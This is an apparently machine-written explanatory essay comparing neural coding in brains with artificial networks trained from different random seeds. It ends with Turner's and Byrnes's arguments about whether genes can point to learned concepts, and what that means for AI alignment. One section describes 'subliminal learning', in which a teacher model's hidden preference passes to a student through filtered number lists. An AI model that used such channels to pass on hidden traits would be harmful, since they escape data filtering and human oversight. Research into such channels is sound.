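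The new results resembled those of Iurilli and Datta. Each odour activated a sparse, scattered group of neurons, and bad odours did not activate a larger share of neurons at the front than at the back. A decoder could identify an odour from the combined activity of many neurons, but it was no more likely to confuse two bad odours than to confuse a bad odour with a good one.

Yet when Howe and colleagues stimulated the neurons directly, activating the front of the area caused avoidance and activating the back caused attraction. The front and back also contained different proportions of several molecular cell types. Neurons at the front preferentially sent fibres to the medial amygdala, and those at the back to the nucleus accumbens, an area involved in reward. The researchers manipulated the neurons that project to each target and showed that the medial amygdala route contributes to innate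 avoidance and the nucleus accumbens route to innate attraction.

Genes can therefore set up outputs with opposite effects at the two ends of the area. It is less clear how a natural odour comes to favour one output over the other. Howe and colleagues propose that downstream areas extract whether an odour is good or bad from the combined activity of many neurons. The recordings may have missed part of the process, because the mice's heads were fixed in place and they showed no reliable attraction or avoidance during imaging. Responses to the odours also weakened after the first few puffs.

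There is a similar puzzle at the next stage, in the medial amygdala, which responds to odours from other mice and from other species. Many of these odours trigger instinctive behaviour. *Lack of spatial segregation in the representation of pheromones and kairomones* found that the responses to different odours were not spatially separate, and that their layout reflected neither the behaviour the odours trigger nor whether the odours are attractive.

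These findings weaken the idea that innate circuits use separate channels and learned ones use scattered codes. They are less of a problem for the distinction between fixed and individual wiring, because Iurilli and Datta compared how well neurons distinguish odours within each mouse. An innate readout needs the connections from an odour to a reaction to work the same way across mice. A scattered code could meet that requirement if development gave the right weights to the right types of neuron.

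*Development and Organization of the Evolutionarily Conserved Three-Layered Olfactory Cortex* (Klingler, 2017) lists the cortical amygdala as part of the olfactory cortex. A cortical area can evidently support an innate reaction when input from the sense organ reaches it at predictable locations, so the contrast between learned and innate responses to smell is not simply one between cortex and older structures.

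### Piriform neurons are organised by destination

The piriform cortex is not wired entirely at random either. In *Wiring logic of the early rodent olfactory system revealed by high-throughput sequencing*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) labelled individual neurons with random strands of RNA that served as barcodes. The barcodes travelled along each neuron's fibres, so the researchers could find where a neuron sent its branches by cutting up the target areas and reading the barcodes there. They mapped 5,309 neurons in the bulb and 30,433 in the piriform cortex, far more than earlier researchers had traced one at a time.

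Bulb neurons that projected more heavily to the back of the piriform cortex also tended to send branches to the cortical amygdala and the entorhinal cortex. Those that projected more heavily to the front tended to send branches to the anterior olfactory nucleus, another area that processes smells. The piriform neurons at each location projected most strongly to the areas that their bulb inputs also reached directly. An area can thus receive signals from the same bulb neurons both directly and through the piriform cortex.

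Chen and Wilson (2026), in *Spatial segregation of piriform output neurons toward cognitive and emotional networks*, found an even sharper division in rats. They injected one coloured tracer into the basolateral amygdala, which helps animals learn what is dangerous or rewarding, and another into part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps them judge what an odour is worth. Most piriform neurons projecting to the amygdala were towards the back, and most projecting to the orbitofrontal cortex were towards the front. Fewer than 0.1% of the labelled neurons contained both tracers. Tracers miss some neurons, so the true overlap may be larger, but the two groups are clearly distinct.

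This account is consistent with the molecular labels that distinguish piriform neurons by their targets. It is also consistent with *Parallel processing by distinct classes of principal neurons in the olfactory cortex*, which describes two classes of piriform neuron that respond to odours differently and send their output to different areas.

This order concerns where a signal goes next and does not give each odour a standard set of neurons. Development could direct fibres from a whole class of piriform neurons to the amygdala so that information about odours arrives there, but learning would still have to determine which pattern means danger. The barcoding study did find that cells from the upper and lower parts of the bulb had somewhat different connections, so position in the piriform cortex might carry a little information about odour, though nobody has shown that it is enough to identify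 a particular one.

### How random wiring can preserve similarity

*Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain* (Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues, 2018) explains why mice can agree about which odours are alike even when their piriform neurons receive different inputs. If they disagreed, one mouse might find the smell of lemon similar to orange, while another found it more like fish.

Let xⱼ be the activity of glomerulus j for one odour, and let wᵢⱼ be the strength of its connection to piriform neuron i. The neuron's total input is:

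hᵢ(x) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ

In a simple version of the problem, development draws each weight independently at random, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Now take a second odour, with glomerular activity y, multiply each neuron's inputs for the two odours, and average over all N neurons:

(1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(x)hᵢ(y) ≈ σ² Σⱼ xⱼyⱼ

Products that involve two different glomeruli are as often negative as positive, so they cancel out over many neurons. The remaining terms on the right depend on the activity of the glomeruli and the variance of the weights, but not on the individual weights. Since the glomeruli respond in much the same way in every mouse, the similarities between odours are also about the same across mice.

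To see the cancellation in a small example, suppose there are only two glomeruli, every weight is 1 or −1, and the four possible pairs of weights are equally common. Bulb fibres excite their targets, so a negative weight stands for the inhibition that accompanies the excitation.

| Weights | Input from odour A, (2, 1) | Input from odour B, (1, 2) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
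| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 | 9 |

The products average 4, the same as the result from the glomeruli, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2. If Anna and Ben were mice, the neuron with weights (1, 1) might be at the front of Anna's piriform cortex and the back of Ben's without changing the average.

Real neurons fire only when their input is strong enough, but odours with more similar inputs still activate more of the same neurons. Suppose each odour activates the 10% of neurons that receive the strongest input, and the inputs follow a bell curve. Two odours with unrelated inputs then share about 10% of their active neurons. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the odours share about a third, and identical odours share all of them.

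The cancellation is approximate, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. In the model by Schaffer and colleagues, telling odours apart takes far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex contains, but making different brains agree about new odours may take nearly all of them. The same reasoning applies to the two halves of one brain, because random wiring would make an odour activate different sets of neurons on the left and right even though both halves share genes and a life history.

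Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020), in *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odour space*, found that related odours produce related patterns of activity in both the olfactory bulb and the piriform cortex. The piriform cortex groups related odours more tightly. This grouping depends on connections within the area, and mere exposure to odours can change it. Even so, the relations between odours were similar in different mice.

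People's visual codes likewise share a geometry without sharing a layout. Random wiring could explain how this arises, at least in the piriform cortex. The shared geometry helps a learned readout but not one with preset weights. For example, a mouse that has learned to fear one odour will be wary of similar ones, whichever neurons represent them.

### A code that changes over weeks

Even within one mouse, the set of piriform neurons that responds to an odour gradually changes. Neuroscientists call this *representational drift* when the animal's surroundings and behaviour stay much the same. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021) recorded from the same piriform neurons over several weeks.

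On any given day, the activity of these neurons distinguished the odours well. But when the researchers trained a decoder on the first day and kept its weights fixed, its performance fell steadily and was close to chance after 32 days, a short time for an animal that can live for two years or more. Responses continued to drift even after the mice had learned to associate an odour with a shock. Smelling an odour every day slowed the drift, but the drift sped up again once the daily exposure stopped.

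Daily exposure to an odour made the responses to it more stable. Electrodes can move to different neurons during long recordings, but that would not explain this effect.

Another reply is that mice remember odours for months, so a stable code must exist somewhere. It could be in another area, or the connections from the piriform cortex could change along with the code. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) examined the second possibility in *Stable task information from an unstable population code*, using recordings from a part of the mouse cortex that represents position and movement during a familiar task. Drift there was partly predictable, which made it easier to compensate for, but a fixed readout still became less accurate. The researchers calculated that a biologically plausible amount of synaptic change would be enough to track the drift.

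Learned readouts may well cope with drift by continuing to learn, but a hardwired pointer with fixed weights set by the genome could not. Drift therefore means that the problem of finding a concept in different brains also arises within a single brain over time, at least in this part of the cortex.

### The same division in flies

Fruit flies have far fewer neurons than mice, so researchers can examine their wiring more completely. In flies, signals from each receptor also go to a fixed glomerulus, and from there to the mushroom body, which is necessary for learned responses to odours, and the lateral horn, which supports innate ones. Sosulski and colleagues point out the resemblance to the mouse, even though about 600 million years of evolution separate the two animals.

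Each mushroom body contains about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, and a typical one receives input from about seven glomeruli. Caron, Ruta and colleagues (2013), in *Random convergence of olfactory inputs in the Drosophila mushroom body*, identified inputs to 200 Kenyon cells and found no pattern in the combinations. Knowing some of a cell's inputs did not help predict the others, and neither the odours the glomeruli respond to nor their developmental origin explained which glomeruli were combined.

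There are about 50 glomeruli, so a Kenyon cell could receive input from any of about 100 million different sets of seven. If every set were equally likely, two flies with 2,000 Kenyon cells each would probably have no set in common.

Some sets are more likely than others. *Structured sampling of olfactory input by the fly mushroom body* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) mapped these connections in an electron-microscope image of a whole fly brain. Inputs from a group of glomeruli that respond mostly to food odours connected to the same Kenyon cells more often than expected by chance, partly because their fibres branch close together. Development can therefore make some combinations more common, and perhaps devote more of the mushroom body to odours that matter to flies. This bias makes it more likely that some cell will respond to a food odour, but does not determine which cell.

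In the lateral horn, by contrast, Fişek and Wilson (2014) found the same types of neuron in different flies, and each type received input from a consistent combination of glomeruli (*Stereotyped connectivity and computations in higher-order olfactory neurons*). An innate reaction can depend on such a neuron because its type and inputs are predictable.

The fly also allows a nearly direct test of a fixed readout attached to a variable code. The Kenyon cells in each mushroom body signal to only 34 output neurons, and researchers can recognise each type in every fly. In *Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons*, Hige, Aso and colleagues (2015) measured how these neurons respond to odours and found that the same output neuron could have very different preferences in different flies.

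Random wiring does not seem to be the main reason that output neurons respond differently from fly to fly. In a single fly, matching output neurons on the left and right responded to odors in nearly the same way, even though the two mushroom bodies develop their wiring separately. The differences between flies also depended on a gene needed for learning. An output neuron that pools hundreds of Kenyon cells may average away much of the randomness in their inputs, as a broad readout in the mouse might. If so, the flies' readouts differed mostly because of experience.

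### How far the case extends to primates

People have the same two areas, but much less is known about them. In *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks*, Noto, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note that the human bulb sends fibres directly to the cortical amygdala, but they found no human study that focused on this area or reported activity in it. Rodents also have a second smell system that humans and many other primates lack, specialised for chemicals such as pheromones. So it would be premature to assume that people's innate reactions to odours, whatever they are, use the same circuit as a mouse's.

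Kehl and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, recorded from single neurons in patients and describe the human piriform cortex as having no apparent map of odours. *Human olfaction* (Beiersdorfer, Rothermel and Lohr, 2024) reports that some of the neurons that responded to odours in both the piriform cortex and the amygdala also responded to related pictures and words. No genetic rule about receptors could link a smell to its written name, so these neurons must have acquired part of their role through learning.

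The piriform cortex differs from the rest of the primate cortex in ways that affect the comparison. Klingler describes it as evolutionarily old, with three layers and direct input from the olfactory bulb. Most of the human cortex has six layers and receives its sensory input through the thalamus. Sights and sounds also have an order that odours lack, such as position in the visual field or pitch, and the cortex preserves much of it in maps. The piriform cortex has no such map, and no regions specialised for particular kinds of odour in the way that other regions are for faces and places.

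The piriform cortex is better compared with concept coding at finer scales, where neighbouring neurons in the human medial temporal lobe can represent unrelated people and places. In both regions, a neuron's position is a poor guide to what it represents, but nobody knows whether random input is the cause in both.

Drift may not occur in all of the primate cortex either. McMahon, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Face-selective neurons maintain consistent visual responses across months*, tracked individual neurons in a macaque face patch and found that their responses to a set of pictures hardly changed, in some cases for as long as a year. A fixed readout of those neurons could have kept working in the same monkey, but to work in a second monkey it would have to be connected to neurons with the same preferences.

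## Artificial networks trained from different random starts

Nobody can grow the same brain twice and change only the initial strength of its synapses. Identical twins come closest, but they also differ in experience, and their brain scans are noisy. Researchers can run a close equivalent of this experiment with artificial neural networks. They keep the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), the training data and the learning rule the same, and change only the *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting weights. A seed often sets the order of the training data too, but researchers can hold that order constant. They can then record every unit's exact response to any input.

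### Why a unit's number means nothing before training

A network's hidden units, which lie between its input and output, are numbered arbitrarily. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) explain that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes.

Suppose a network has two inputs and two hidden units, and each hidden unit's activity is the weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. Unit 1 has incoming weights (1, −1) and unit 2 has (−1, 1). The output is unit 1's activity minus unit 2's. A picture of a dog produces the inputs (3, 1), so the hidden units have activities of 2 and 0 and the output is 2. A picture of a car produces (1, 3), so the activities are 0 and 2 and the output is −2.

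If we swap the two units, the output is still 2 for the dog and −2 for the car, but now unit 1 responds to the car. A readout wired to unit 1 in advance would detect dogs in one network and cars in the other.

The same holds for a layer of any size. Let x be the input, W₁ and W₂ the incoming and outgoing weights, b a list of constants, and σ the function that turns each unit's input into its activity. A permutation matrix P reorders the units, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order. Because σ acts on each unit separately, it makes no difference whether we reorder the units before or after applying it:

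W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x + b) = W₂σ(W₁x + b)

A layer of 512 units has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orderings, far more than the roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. A network with three such layers has about 10³⁵⁰⁰.

The starting weights of every unit in such a layer come from the same random distribution, so before training all units are equally likely to end up with a particular role. If exactly one of the 512 units will come to detect dogs, a readout wired to a unit chosen in advance has a 1 in 512 chance of being connected to the right one. Input and output units have predictable roles, because the same pixel always feeds the same input unit and the labels in the training data determine which output unit stands for dogs.

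### Networks agree on categories more than on individual pictures

If trained networks differed only in the order of their units, the distances between activity patterns would be the same in every network. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, using ten copies of All-CNN-C, a small image-recognition network. The copies had different starting weights but saw the same pictures in the same order, and each classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of new pictures correctly.

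The researchers then showed each network 1,000 pictures from ten categories and compared the networks' representational geometries layer by layer, using the squared correlation between their tables of distances. The tables were very similar in the first layer, but the average squared correlation fell to 44% in the last. In a second design, it fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network that neuroscientists often compare with the visual cortex, it fell to 62% and then rose to 84% in the layer before the output.

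These percentages depend on the distance measure. Mehrer and colleagues used one based on correlation, which is common in neuroscience. With straight-line distance, agreement in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 74% instead of 44%. But agreement declined in deeper layers with every measure they tried. Changing the starting weights made about as much difference as training the networks on entirely separate pictures from the same categories.

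The networks were much more alike in how they arranged the categories. When the researchers averaged the patterns within each category and compared the averages, agreement in the last layer was 88%. The position of dogs relative to cars was therefore mostly consistent across networks, while the arrangement of individual dogs varied. This makes sense because training required the networks to separate the categories but did not constrain the arrangement within each one. The differences between networks also grew with training, with agreement highest after the first pass through the pictures and declining as accuracy improved.

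People's visual codes, like the networks', seem to diverge more at finer levels of detail, but scanner noise cannot explain the divergence between networks. The network results make it plausible that two brains with the same genes and the same experience would still develop somewhat different fine codes, though they cannot show how different those codes would be.

### Few single units have a counterpart

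Whether a pointer to a single neuron could work depends on whether individual units recur across networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined this in GPT-2, an early language model now used mainly as a test case. They took five versions trained from different random seeds and recorded every unit's activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each unit in one version, they found the unit in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

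With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate well by chance, so the researchers repeated the search using random mixtures of units and subtracted the best correlation from that search. They called a unit universal if the remaining correlation, averaged over the other four versions, was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 units qualified, or about 1.3%, compared with about 4% in the small one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary.

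Many of the universal units had a clear function, such as responding when the previous token contained a comma or when the text was medical. A unit's best match also tended to be at a similar depth in the other network, so a unit's layer gives some information about its role, but its number within the layer does not. According to *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), such units appear early in training, over 80% remain universal at later stages, and removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

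Even for these units, a readout would need to find the right unit number in each network. The other units may well carry shared information too, but it would be spread across several units, in a different combination in each network.

### When the measuring tool has its own seed

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use *sparse autoencoders* to look for more meaningful components. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the language model's activity from a large dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction in the space of activity patterns, and only a few are active at once:

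h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + zₙeₙ

Here h is the model's activity, the e's are the features' directions, and most of the z's are zero at any moment. If the features were the model's real components, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one autoencoder with a unique partner in another, so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means identical directions), and if matching by input weights and matching by output weights gave the same partner.

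Two autoencoders trained from different random starts on Pythia-160M, a small language model, each learned a dictionary of about 32,000 features, but the dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given dictionary appeared in none of the others.

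This variation comes from the measurement, since only one language model was measured, so it does not show how much two language models differ. A study that compared autoencoder features across two language models would mix variation from the measurement with variation between the models. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models' own units.

Later work suggests that the differences between runs are less serious than one might conclude from the percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of closely matching one in another run. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to superficial details such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the model's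 predictions.

Together, the unstable features also covered much the same part of the activity space in each run. The autoencoders had apparently found the same subspace but divided it up differently, as two people might describe the same floor plan using axes that point in different directions.

Some stable features are the language model's own units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined a related tool, the transcoder, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Most features that recurred across transcoders trained from different seeds corresponded to single units. A dictionary of a million features contained only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's 20,480 units if we count positive and negative activity separately.

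### Finding the match after training

Researchers have several methods for working out how two trained networks correspond. These methods require different information, but all of them require access to the networks after learning.

The most direct way to match two networks is to pair their units. Ainsworth and colleagues describe one method that runs both networks on the same data and pairs units with similar activity. Another compares only the weights, so it needs no data. Both networks receive the same pixels in the same order, so the method can directly compare the incoming weights of their first hidden layers. After pairing those units, it can compare the weights leading into the next layer. It adjusts one layer's pairing at a time until the overall match stops improving, usually within seconds or minutes.

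Matching the units of two networks well lets researchers average the networks' weights. Without matching, the average usually performs badly because it blends units with unrelated roles. After matching, Ainsworth and colleagues averaged two independently trained networks with no loss of performance on a standard set of small pictures. On the larger ImageNet collection, matching helped, but the average still performed worse than the original networks. Matching also assumes that each unit has one counterpart, and the GPT-2 results suggest that close counterparts can be rare.

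*Relative representations* avoid pairing units. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) choose a set of examples, called anchors, and describe every other item by its similarity to each anchor, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two activity patterns.

In the earlier example of two-unit brains, brain A's patterns were (3, 0) for a face, (2, 1) for a dog and (0, 3) for a house. Brain B's were (0, −3), (1, −2) and (3, 0). With the face and the house as anchors, the dog's cosine similarities are 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 to the face and 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 to the house in both brains. A readout that takes these two similarities as input would work in either brain without adjustment.

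Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words or texts. Two programs had learned them from different text. For about 20,000 words, the average cosine similarity between a word's two embeddings was close to zero. When the researchers instead described each word by its similarity to 300 anchor words, the average rose to 0.86. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that this method can also join part of one network to part of another trained from a different random start, without further training.

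The method requires both networks to process the same anchors, or known equivalents such as translations, and someone has to know which pattern each anchor produces in each network. It also assumes that the angles between patterns are nearly the same in both networks. The findings of Mehrer and colleagues suggest that this holds better for broad categories than for individual pictures.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translating between two text models' embeddings without any matched examples. Their program, vec2vec, receives a collection of embeddings from each model, computed from different texts, and learns to convert both into a common space and back. It is trained to produce translations that a second program cannot distinguish from the target model's real embeddings, to recover the original embedding after translating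 it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

The researchers tested each translation against 8,192 candidate texts. For pairs of models built on different underlying networks, the correct text was the closest match in 82% to 100% of cases. Comparing the raw embeddings without translation did no better than chance for these pairs. The models differed in design and training data as well as in their seeds, so this is strong evidence that text models learn a similar geometry.

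The method needs a great deal of data. The main tests used a million embeddings from each model. With only 10,000 from one of the models, accuracy in one test fell to 1%, compared with 81% with 50,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers had to train the program several times and keep the best result. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, accuracy between models with different underlying networks ranged from 1% to 60%. Results were also much weaker for CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

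### What a shared start can do

A unit's number can be meaningful across two networks if they begin with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to favour cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, then ask it for its favourite animal.

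In a replication reported in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that preferred cats. The share of the student's answers that named cats rose from 3.1% before training to 91.1% afterwards. It was 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

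A simpler experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the starting weights matter. They trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. It had ten digit outputs and some auxiliary outputs that its training ignored. They then trained student networks to reproduce only the auxiliary outputs in response to random noise. This training included no digit images or labels. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher then classified 75% of digits correctly, while one with different starting weights classified 9.5% correctly, about chance.

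The mathematics is short if the changes in the weights are small. Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be a matrix that records how much each auxiliary output changes when each weight changes. Before the student learns anything, its auxiliary outputs differ from the teacher's by about JΔ. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, we multiply it by Δ:

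Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's change. This argument fails when the student starts from different weights. The difference between the two networks' outputs then mostly reflects their unrelated starting weights, and reducing that difference need not teach the student anything about digits.

A shared start helps but is not always necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what the teacher and student had in common, using two families of small language models, Pythia and OLMo. They first had to retrain some models because versions that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. The table shows how often a student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the typical gain in the runs where it did.

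| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
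| OLMo: training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Some preference passed between different models in every condition, but usually far less than between copies of the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. When the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. But that method can expose the student to the teacher's probabilities for animal names, so it is a weaker test of a hidden signal.

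*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that the effect requires networks to have the same starting weights, unless training on similar data gives them the relevant structures anyway. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that training does sometimes provide enough common structure. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they adjusted all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still observed it in that case.

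The second row of the table is the most relevant to brains. Those models started with identical weights and were trained on the same text in different orders, and the difference in order alone greatly reduced the transfer. So even if two brains started with identical synapses, different experiences could gradually make their codes incompatible. Genes cannot provide an identical start in any case, because the genome is too small to specify every synapse.

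### Networks with a simulated cortical sheet

The units in an ordinary network layer have no physical arrangement like that of neurons in the cortex. In *A unifying framework for functional organization in early and higher ventral visual cortex*, Margalit and colleagues (2024) gave each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. They trained the network both to form useful representations of pictures without category labels and to give nearby units similar responses.

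An early layer developed smooth maps of line orientation, much like those in the primary visual cortex. In a later layer, units that preferred faces, bodies or places formed patches. Nobody had programmed a face region, so general learning and a pressure towards smooth maps can be enough to produce one.

Networks trained from different random seeds developed similar kinds of patches in different arrangements. The arrangements can differ because the rule about nearby units depends on the distance between them and doesn't favour any particular place for faces. People's face regions are much more consistent in position, so something else must guide their placement, such as the map of the visual field or connections that exist before learning.

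### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Development gives cortical neurons an area, a cell type and ordered inputs before learning begins, so they are not interchangeable in the way that a network's hidden units are. Swapping a neuron in the visual cortex with one in the motor cortex, for example, would change what the brain does. Comparing the cortex to artificial networks therefore makes a concept's location among cortical regions seem more arbitrary than it is. The comparison works better for neurons of the same type within a small patch of cortex, where genes provide few ways to tell one cell from another.

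In other respects, the networks probably understate how much brains differ. The copies that Mehrer and colleagues trained all saw the same pictures in the same order, which no two people do. A network's weights also stay fixed after training, while synapses keep changing and the set of neurons that respond to an odour can change over weeks.

It is also unclear how closely the size of the differences between networks matches the size of the differences between brains. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared image-recognition networks of different designs with each other and with two monkeys. The networks had learned from the same pictures, yet they were not significantly more alike than the monkeys. But the networks differed in architecture as well as in starting weights, and two monkeys are a very small sample. Most artificial networks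 also learn by adjusting every weight using an error signal computed at the output, and neuroscientists still dispute whether the cortex does anything similar.

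## The argument that a genome cannot refer to a learned concept

In July 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that genes cannot hardwire reactions to most human concepts, just as a programmer cannot write code before training that will find an AI system's concept of a tree. The essay is in ordinary prose, but the reasoning has four steps:

1. People learn the concept during their lives.
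2. Its neural address is not predictable before they learn it.
3. A hardwired detector needs an address that is predictable before learning.
4. Genes therefore cannot hardwire a detector for the concept.

Death is the main example, but Turner draws the same conclusion about thoughts of one's family, of seeking power and of being scammed. Another example is the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to stick with something because of money or effort already spent. Someone might sit through a dull film because the ticket was expensive, or keep a failing shop open because it took ten years to build. These situations have no sight or sound in common, so a sunk-cost detector would need input from learned concepts. Turner thinks the bias probably develops as a by-product of how people learn, without a genetically dedicated circuit.

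Turner accepts that innate circuits can respond to signals from the senses. This may weaken one of the examples, love of family, which Turner concedes may not be very inaccessible to genes, partly because relatives are usually close enough to see and hear. An innate circuit might respond to a mother's face or voice, but it would be less likely to respond to a letter from her.

### What Turner thinks follows for AI

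Turner's interest in the question comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- Evolution found a way for genes to reach learned concepts, and AI researchers could use a similar one.
- Evolution found a way, but researchers cannot copy it.
- Genes cannot directly reach most of the concepts and thoughts that matter in human life.

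Turner argues for the third and thinks that either it or the first would matter enormously for alignment. People do come to care about dogs, food and family. If the third is right and no innate circuit detects those concepts, people must learn to care about them from cruder signals, and something similar might work for an AI system whose concepts its designers cannot locate.

The three options are not mutually exclusive. Genes might reach a few concepts through rough cues and miss the rest, which would make the first and third both partly true. One critic defended the second option, arguing that a method that works in human brains might fail in a far more capable system with much stranger concepts.

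### Byrnes's version of the problem

Turner's essay draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, who starts from the broader claim that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum *learn from scratch* (*“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, revised 2026). Byrnes means that their output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and becomes useful only through learning. Defined broadly, these structures make up over 90% of the human brain.

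Under this claim, genes could still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which each area learns. Learning from scratch can even produce behaviour that most people would call innate. For example, a hypothetical bird could hatch with a circuit that recognises good song but no knowledge of how to sing, then learn by trial and error to produce songs that the circuit recognises as good.

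Byrnes offers several kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not yet control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth. Different parts of the cortex also have broadly similar structures but do very different jobs, as one would expect if similar learning methods had worked on different inputs. In places such as the cerebellum, tiny neurons seem to combine nearby inputs at random, and other neurons would have to learn how to use the result. Byrnes gives the most weight to how many facts about the brain the hypothesis has helped to explain, which is hard for anyone else to assess.

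Infants are a difficult test because their early brain responses to faces and scenes could be learned. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. The mouse's cortical amygdala does look like an exception, because it is part of the olfactory cortex but helps produce innate avoidance of a chemical from foxes. Byrnes allows for minor exceptions, and Turner's argument could hold despite larger ones, because Turner considers learning from scratch sufficient but not necessary to make concepts inaccessible. Genes could give an area of cortex a head start on learning faces while leaving it unpredictable where that area will encode any particular face.

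If Byrnes is right, a person's knowledge is a huge learned structure with no labels that an innate circuit could read. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks Byrnes is stupid. Byrnes believes that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, with circuitry in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Rita's remark should affect that circuitry, but Byrnes understands it through learned concepts of Rita, politics and conversation.

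Byrnes rejects two quick answers. One is that genes connect the relevant neurons to the circuit, which doesn't explain how genes could pick out those neurons. The other is that the brain learns the connection, but learning needs a signal, such as a reward or an error signal, to show when the connection is right. Byrnes therefore asks more of an explanation than Turner does, because replacing a hardwired pointer with a learned one still leaves the source of that signal unexplained.

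Specifying the right region would not be enough either. The online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) adds an example that shows why. Suppose Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute, or that Fang does. The two messages involve the same kinds of information, and probably much the same regions, but the listener may react to them very differently. The paper also restates the problem and outlines a solution based on simple innate detectors and learning in the amygdala.

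Byrnes thinks this puzzle has a solution, because people plainly have social reactions to learned concepts. Byrnes acknowledges that one could instead conclude that no solution exists and the cortex therefore does not learn from scratch. Byrnes is very confident about the problem and the role of simple innate detectors, but much less confident about the proposed circuits for particular social instincts.

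### How this differs from Harnad's problem

Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, and Asterisk describes it as a version of the problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to the system that uses them, not only to the people who interpret them. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols that the reader does not understand.

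Harnad proposed connecting the most basic symbols to the senses. Someone who can recognize horses by sight can attach the word "horse" to them and then use the word to build more complex descriptions.

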